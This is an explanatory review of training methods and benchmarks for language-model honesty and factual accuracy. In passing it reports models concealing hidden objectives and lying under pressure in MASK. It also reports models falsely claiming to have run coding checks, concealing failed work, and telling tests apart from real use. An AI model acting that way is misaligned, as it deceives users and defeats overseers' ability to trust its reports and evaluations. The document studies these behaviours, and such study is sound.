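Self-report fine-tuning, a narrower form of honesty training, teaches a model to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. *Split Personality Training* describes results in which models trained this way also admitted to hidden objectives they had been instructed to conceal. But such results can be misleading. In *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li applied the method to models trained to follow a secret instruction and found that it may erase the secret behaviour itself. A model that no longer follows the instruction has nothing to hide, so its truthful report is little evidence of whether it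 would have been honest before the training.

### Reinforcement learning on beneficial traits

The largest test of transfer comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness about uncertainty, fairness and willingness to accept correction. For each trait, a language model wrote realistic conversations in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering, with criteria for what a good response should do and avoid. A truthfulness scenario might require the model being trained to correct an unsupported medical claim, or to separate measured results from assumed ones in a scientific analysis.

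These conversations made up 5 percent of the training data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. The baseline model had the same amount of training on standard data only. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models on tests developed independently of the training conversations, including MASK and other tests of deception.

| Domains in the trait data | Tests | Better than baseline | Average change |
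|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | All 53 | 44 | +9.1 points |
| All 12 | The 16 based on real use | 14 | +3.6 points |
| Health only | 19 outside health | 17 | +11.3 points |

The last row is the best evidence of transfer. Training on health conversations raised the score for avoiding deception in the model's reasoning from 59.5 to 66.3 percent, and the score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks from 13.6 to 40.0 percent. It also raised a general measure of alignment from 84.0 to 87.7 percent, but this increase wasn't statistically significant. In the opposite experiment, a model whose trait data left out health and science still improved on tests of health advice.

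The improvement seems to come from the reward rather than the conversations. Seven of ten representative tests improved significantly when Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded beneficial traits, but none did when they used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following.

Some honesty experiments fail a test like this. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes training a model on either true or false answers to one kind of question, then testing it on unrelated subjects, such as topics censored in China. Training changed the model's answers by the same amount whether the answers it was trained on were true or false. Without the comparison with false answers, the change could have looked like an effect of honesty.

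More frequent refusals may partly explain OpenAI's result, since refusing is an easy way to avoid lying. The trained model refused 23.9 percent of prompts in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2 percent for the baseline. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at prompts that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. Refusals also rose in everyday conversations, from 1.5 to 2.7 percent, which is a drawback.

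The model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave better in them. It improved on most of the tests built from real use, which it is less likely to recognise as tests, but by much less than on the full set. Those tests may have left less room for improvement, so the difference doesn't show whether the model learned to recognise tests.

The study's statistical tests mainly account for variation between test questions, not between training runs. The trained model also scored 7.1 points higher on a software engineering test, a strange effect of a small amount of training in truthfulness and fairness. One of the two runs may have turned out better than usual for unrelated reasons. The health-only experiment and the helpfulness control make it unlikely that chance explains all the results, but repeating the experiment on other companies' models would be useful.

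Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether honest behaviour survives attempts to undo it. When both models were given a prompt that encouraged bad medical advice, the baseline's average score on five health and mental health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. The trained model also held up better when further fine-tuning rewarded bad medical advice. However, the comparison model in that experiment had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

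### How each method identifies a lie

The three approaches need different kinds of evidence that a statement is dishonest.

| Method | How training identifies dishonesty | When this is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Lie detector in labelling | Known truths and lies for a sample of answers, and access to the model's internal activity | The new answers or lies differ from the sample |
| Confessions | The model's own report, which a judge compares with the answer | The model hasn't noticed the problem, or the judge can't check the report |
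| Beneficial traits | A grader applies written criteria to an invented situation | The grader can't tell what the model represents as true |

If a model represents Sydney as the capital of Australia, even a perfectly honest confession will not correct the error, because the model's answer was not a lie. A grader with the right criteria would penalise the answer, but it would penalise honest errors and lies alike. A lie detector could in principle tell them apart by reading the model's internal activity, but it would have to be trained on examples in which researchers know what the model represents as true.

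DolusChat supplies such examples by putting the truth in the prompt. To study lies about a model's own knowledge or aims, researchers often use models trained to lie, but this may not work. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, found that many such models can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. A model trained to say that Sydney is Australia's capital is lying only if it still represents Canberra as the capital. It may instead have come to treat Sydney as the capital for every purpose, or learned to produce the word "Sydney" as a reflex. A detector trained on that model would then learn to recognise something other than lying, so preference labels based on the detector wouldn't reward honesty.

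## How can one tell whether a trained model is more truthful?

The best evidence comes from testing the same model before and after training, on subjects the training did not cover. The test should count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and the judge of those answers should have had no part in the training. Few published results meet this standard. Each popular test measures only part of truthfulness, and a model can improve on most of them without making fewer false statements.

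### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracy theories. They wanted to provoke "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model gives because they are common in its training text. They began with questions that some people answer wrongly, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 of the same kind without trying them on the model.

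In the main version of the test, the model writes a short answer and a person judges whether it is true. The best GPT-3 setup was truthful on 58 percent of questions, compared with 94 percent for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

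That trend has since reversed. *The MASK Benchmark* points out that even larger models score higher on TruthfulQA, so a high score may mainly show that a model knows more. This matters less when comparing one model before and after preference training, because the model's knowledge changes little.

An answer counts as truthful if it makes no false statement, so a model that answered "No comment" to everything would score 100 percent for truthfulness. Lin and colleagues therefore also judged whether answers were informative. Only 21 percent of the best GPT-3 setup's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87 percent of the person's answers. A paper that reports only the share of truthful answers can't show whether training made a model more accurate or more evasive.

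InstructGPT, Zephyr and many other preference-trained models were promoted partly on their TruthfulQA scores. Many researchers use the multiple-choice version because human judging is slow. Originally, the researcher computed the probability that the model gave to each option, without showing it the options together, and took the highest. According to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, researchers later commonly showed the model all the options and asked it to pick one, which makes simple test-taking tricks possible.

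Many of the wrong options are paraphrases of each other, so one trick is to rule out any two that mean the same thing, since only one option can be right. Another is to pick the odd one out. When a language model applied these two tricks to a sample of 256 questions, seeing only the options, it got about two-thirds right. Random guessing would get 22 percent.

The test's creators responded with a version that has only two options per question. Scores on it closely track the old ones, which suggests that models don't use the tricks much unless they have seen examples of the test. But training on such examples could teach the tricks. In a comment on *Gaming TruthfulQA*, one of the creators accepted that the test contains mistakes and said they would do various things differently if designing it in 2025.

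Some of the questions also leaked into training data. In *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, natolambert pointed out that UltraFeedback, the source of the preference pairs in several of the DPO experiments described earlier, contains TruthfulQA prompts. Zephyr 7B, a well-known early DPO model, was trained on UltraFeedback. alvarobartt then added a warning to the page of a similar model, Notus 7B, that its TruthfulQA score was "not realistic". A leak into preference data is especially harmful because DPO then trains the model to favour a judge's preferred answers to the test questions.

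Even without a leak, a small gain is weak evidence that a model has become more truthful, because a score near 50 percent on 817 questions has a margin of error of about 3.4 points in either direction.

### Short factual questions

OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) has 4,326 questions, each with one short, factual answer. A grading model marks every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Google's SimpleQA Verified (2025) is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of these questions. Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience v1.1 uses similar grades, plus one for partly correct answers, and covers fields such as law, health and software engineering.

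With several grades, two models can be ranked in more than one way. The DeepLearning.AI article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives the AA-Omniscience accuracy and hallucination rate of two models from late 2025. The other rows of the table follow from these figures.

| | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 54% | 43% |
| Wrong | 40% | 33% |
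| Partly right or not attempted | 6% | 24% |
| Hallucination rate | 88% | 58% |
| Net score (right minus wrong) | 14 | 10 |

Gemini gave more right answers and had the higher net score, but it also gave more wrong answers. The net score gives right and wrong answers equal and opposite weight. If a wrong answer subtracts more than about 1.5 times what a right answer adds, Claude scores higher.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because Artificial Analysis leaves correct answers out of the calculation. Gemini's rate was 88 percent, but it was wrong on 40 percent of the questions. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and one wrongly would have a hallucination rate of 100 percent. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' ranking, *AA-Omniscience*, a model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 percent. A model with only about a billion parameters can't know many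 of the answers, so it must have declined most of the questions.

### Claim-by-claim checkers

An answer of several paragraphs usually mixes true and false claims, so FactScore and VeriScore check each claim separately. FactScore counts every claim, while VeriScore first drops those that can't be verified, such as opinions and advice. VeriScore searches the web and not just Wikipedia, so it suits a wider range of questions, but its scores depend on what the search returns.

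The 2023 paper FactScore reported that its automated checker's average score for a model came within 2 percentage points of the score from human checkers. The average can be accurate even when the checker misjudges many individual claims, because the mistakes can cancel out. Suppose 800 of a model's 1,000 claims are true, and the checker wrongly rejects 40 of the true claims and wrongly accepts 40 of the 200 false ones. It still reports the correct precision of 80 percent.

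Suppose a developer trains the model with this checker, and the model learns to leave out every claim the checker rejects. It drops 160 false claims and 40 true ones, and keeps the 40 false claims the checker accepts.

| Measure of precision | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True precision | 80% | 95% | 15 points |
| Same checker | 80% | 100% | 20 points |
| Independent checker, equally accurate | 80% | 91% | 11 points |

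The same checker no longer finds any errors, although one claim in 20 is false. The independent checker understates the gain but finds most of the remaining errors. A real policy may also learn to make more of the kind of claim that the training checker wrongly accepts, which would widen the gap. On Liu and colleagues' hospital summaries, the training checker measured nearly twice as large a reduction in contradicted claims as GPT-4o did.

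A second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two tools that rely on Wikipedia will miss the same errors in Wikipedia, and two judging models from one developer may well make the same mistakes. For this reason, Tian and colleagues' human check of factuality tuning was stronger evidence, though the checkers also used Wikipedia.

Precision also rewards saying less, so researchers often combine it with a measure of recall. Nobody has a list of everything that a good answer should contain. The usual substitute is to divide the number of supported claims by a target number, K, and to count anything above K as full recall. With precision P and recall R, the combined score is

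F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The choice of K can decide which answer wins:

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | F1 with K = 10 | F1 with K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 of 10 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Long | 24 of 30 | 80% | 0.89 | 0.80 |

This is why Amatya and colleagues could shift the scores more by changing K than by changing the training method. A paper that reports only F1 should at least report it for several values of K.

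### MASK

Fact-checks can't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. *The MASK Benchmark* tries to do so by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie. It contains 1,500 situations written by people. Of these, 1,000 are public, and the developers keep the other 500 private to detect overfitting. Each situation concerns a fact with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and the test works as follows:

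1. The model responds to a pressure prompt, which gives it a reason to state something false. For example, it may have to write a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass.
2. In separate conversations, the model answers a neutral question about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, it also answers two indirect questions.
3. A judging model works out which answer each response commits to, and a program compares them.

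If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A statement made under pressure that contradicts this belief counts as a lie, even if it is true. The test measures accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the known answer.

The 30 models in the original study date from early 2025 or earlier. Among the ten with published lying rates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 27 percent of situations, and Grok 2 lied most, in 63 percent. Across 27 models, the computation used in training correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. In a post about *The MASK Benchmark*, its developers say they are confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but they are not confident that it declines, because other versions of the measure gave weaker correlations.

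This caution is sensible, because the measure can make larger models look worse than they are. A model with no consistent belief about a fact can't count as lying about it, and larger models answer more consistently. Suppose two models each lie about half of the facts they have beliefs about. If the smaller model has beliefs about 60 percent of the facts and the larger one about 90 percent, their lying rates across all the facts are 30 and 45 percent.

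The automatic labels are good but imperfect, agreeing with researchers' own labels 86.4 percent of the time on 150 examples. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, outside its role, whether its earlier statement had been true. Its replies agreed with the automatic labels in 83.6 percent of cases, which supports the view that these statements are lies and not just errors.

The test's main weakness for evaluating a training method is that it doesn't penalise evasion. The honesty score is 100 percent minus the lying rate, so a model that refused every pressure prompt would get a perfect score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73 percent, yet no model in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46 percent of situations. Some prompts also ask for disinformation aimed at other people, so ordinary training to refuse harmful requests could raise the score. The test doesn't cover lies of omission.

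The system prompt also affects honesty scores. One that asked for honest and truthful responses raised Llama 2 7B's score by 12.2 points and Llama 2 13B's by 8.8 points, without any further training. Directly adjusting the models' internal representations towards honesty raised their scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points respectively. A comparison between a trained and an untrained model therefore needs the same system prompt for both, and a training method should improve honesty more than a one-line instruction does.

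### Leading models in late 2026

Factual recall has improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above 0. On the current version, Claude Fable 5.2 leads the ranking with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79 percent, so it gave wrong answers to about 12 percent of the questions. Earlier in 2026, its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 43, just behind GPT-6 Astra's 44. Fable 5.1's accuracy was 67 percent, which implies wrong answers to about 24 percent.

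The improvement is unlikely to come from easier questions, because version 1.1 removed the ones that had become too easy. Leaked questions don't seem to explain it either. When version 1.1 launched in October 2026, the 86 models tested scored almost the same on its public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points.

Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 percent each. Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, but its hallucination rate works out at more than 50 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon must have given wrong answers to no more than about 4 percent of all questions, but it can't have answered more than about two-thirds correctly, because its net score is below Fable's. As with the 2025 models, the better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

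Developers' own tests are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. The test measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the reported one. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because OpenAI chose conversations in which earlier models had failed, a new model could do better partly by failing on different questions. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complain that the card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items.

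OpenAI also tested whether models misrepresent their own work. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made false reports about coding tasks four times as often as Astra, for example by claiming to have run checks it had not run. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. These tests are designed to provoke dishonesty, so they don't show how common it is in ordinary use.

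The next release may have been worse in this respect. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a report that, in OpenAI's internal testing, GPT-6.2 Astra concealed failed coding work twice as often as another model. This is weak evidence because, as Owen notes, the report's headline doesn't identify the other model.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes hallucination and sycophancy as "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic found that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. This has had only modest effects on behaviour so far, but it is a particular problem for honesty tests, because a model that lies only when it doesn't detect a test would pass them all.

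These documents contain few details about the training behind the scores. OpenAI describes filtered data, reinforcement learning for reasoning, and a large set of examples that teach the model to apply the Model Spec. It attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout training, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, lists the training data and methods of Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much DPO, online reinforcement learning or a larger model contributed to the results.

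The Astra card contains one good example of a control for length. Longer answers tend to score higher on HealthBench Professional, which grades answers to clinicians' questions, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 3,818 characters, and its score fell from 57.2 to 51.8. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, and its score fell from 68.2 to 64.7. The adjustment widened Astra's lead by about two points.

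### Controls for a convincing claim

Anyone who claims that a training method makes a model more truthful should be able to show the following:

- The final judge did not label the training data or supply the reward, and preferably uses different sources of evidence.
- The results give right answers, wrong answers and abstentions as shares of all questions, and list refusals of harmful requests separately.
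- Answers contain about as much relevant detail as before. If they don't, the numbers of correct and incorrect claims should appear alongside precision.
- The test covers subjects that were absent from training, and the researchers have searched the training data for its questions. Private questions, or ones written after training, are better still.
- People with access to sources have checked a random sample of answers from both models without knowing which model wrote which.
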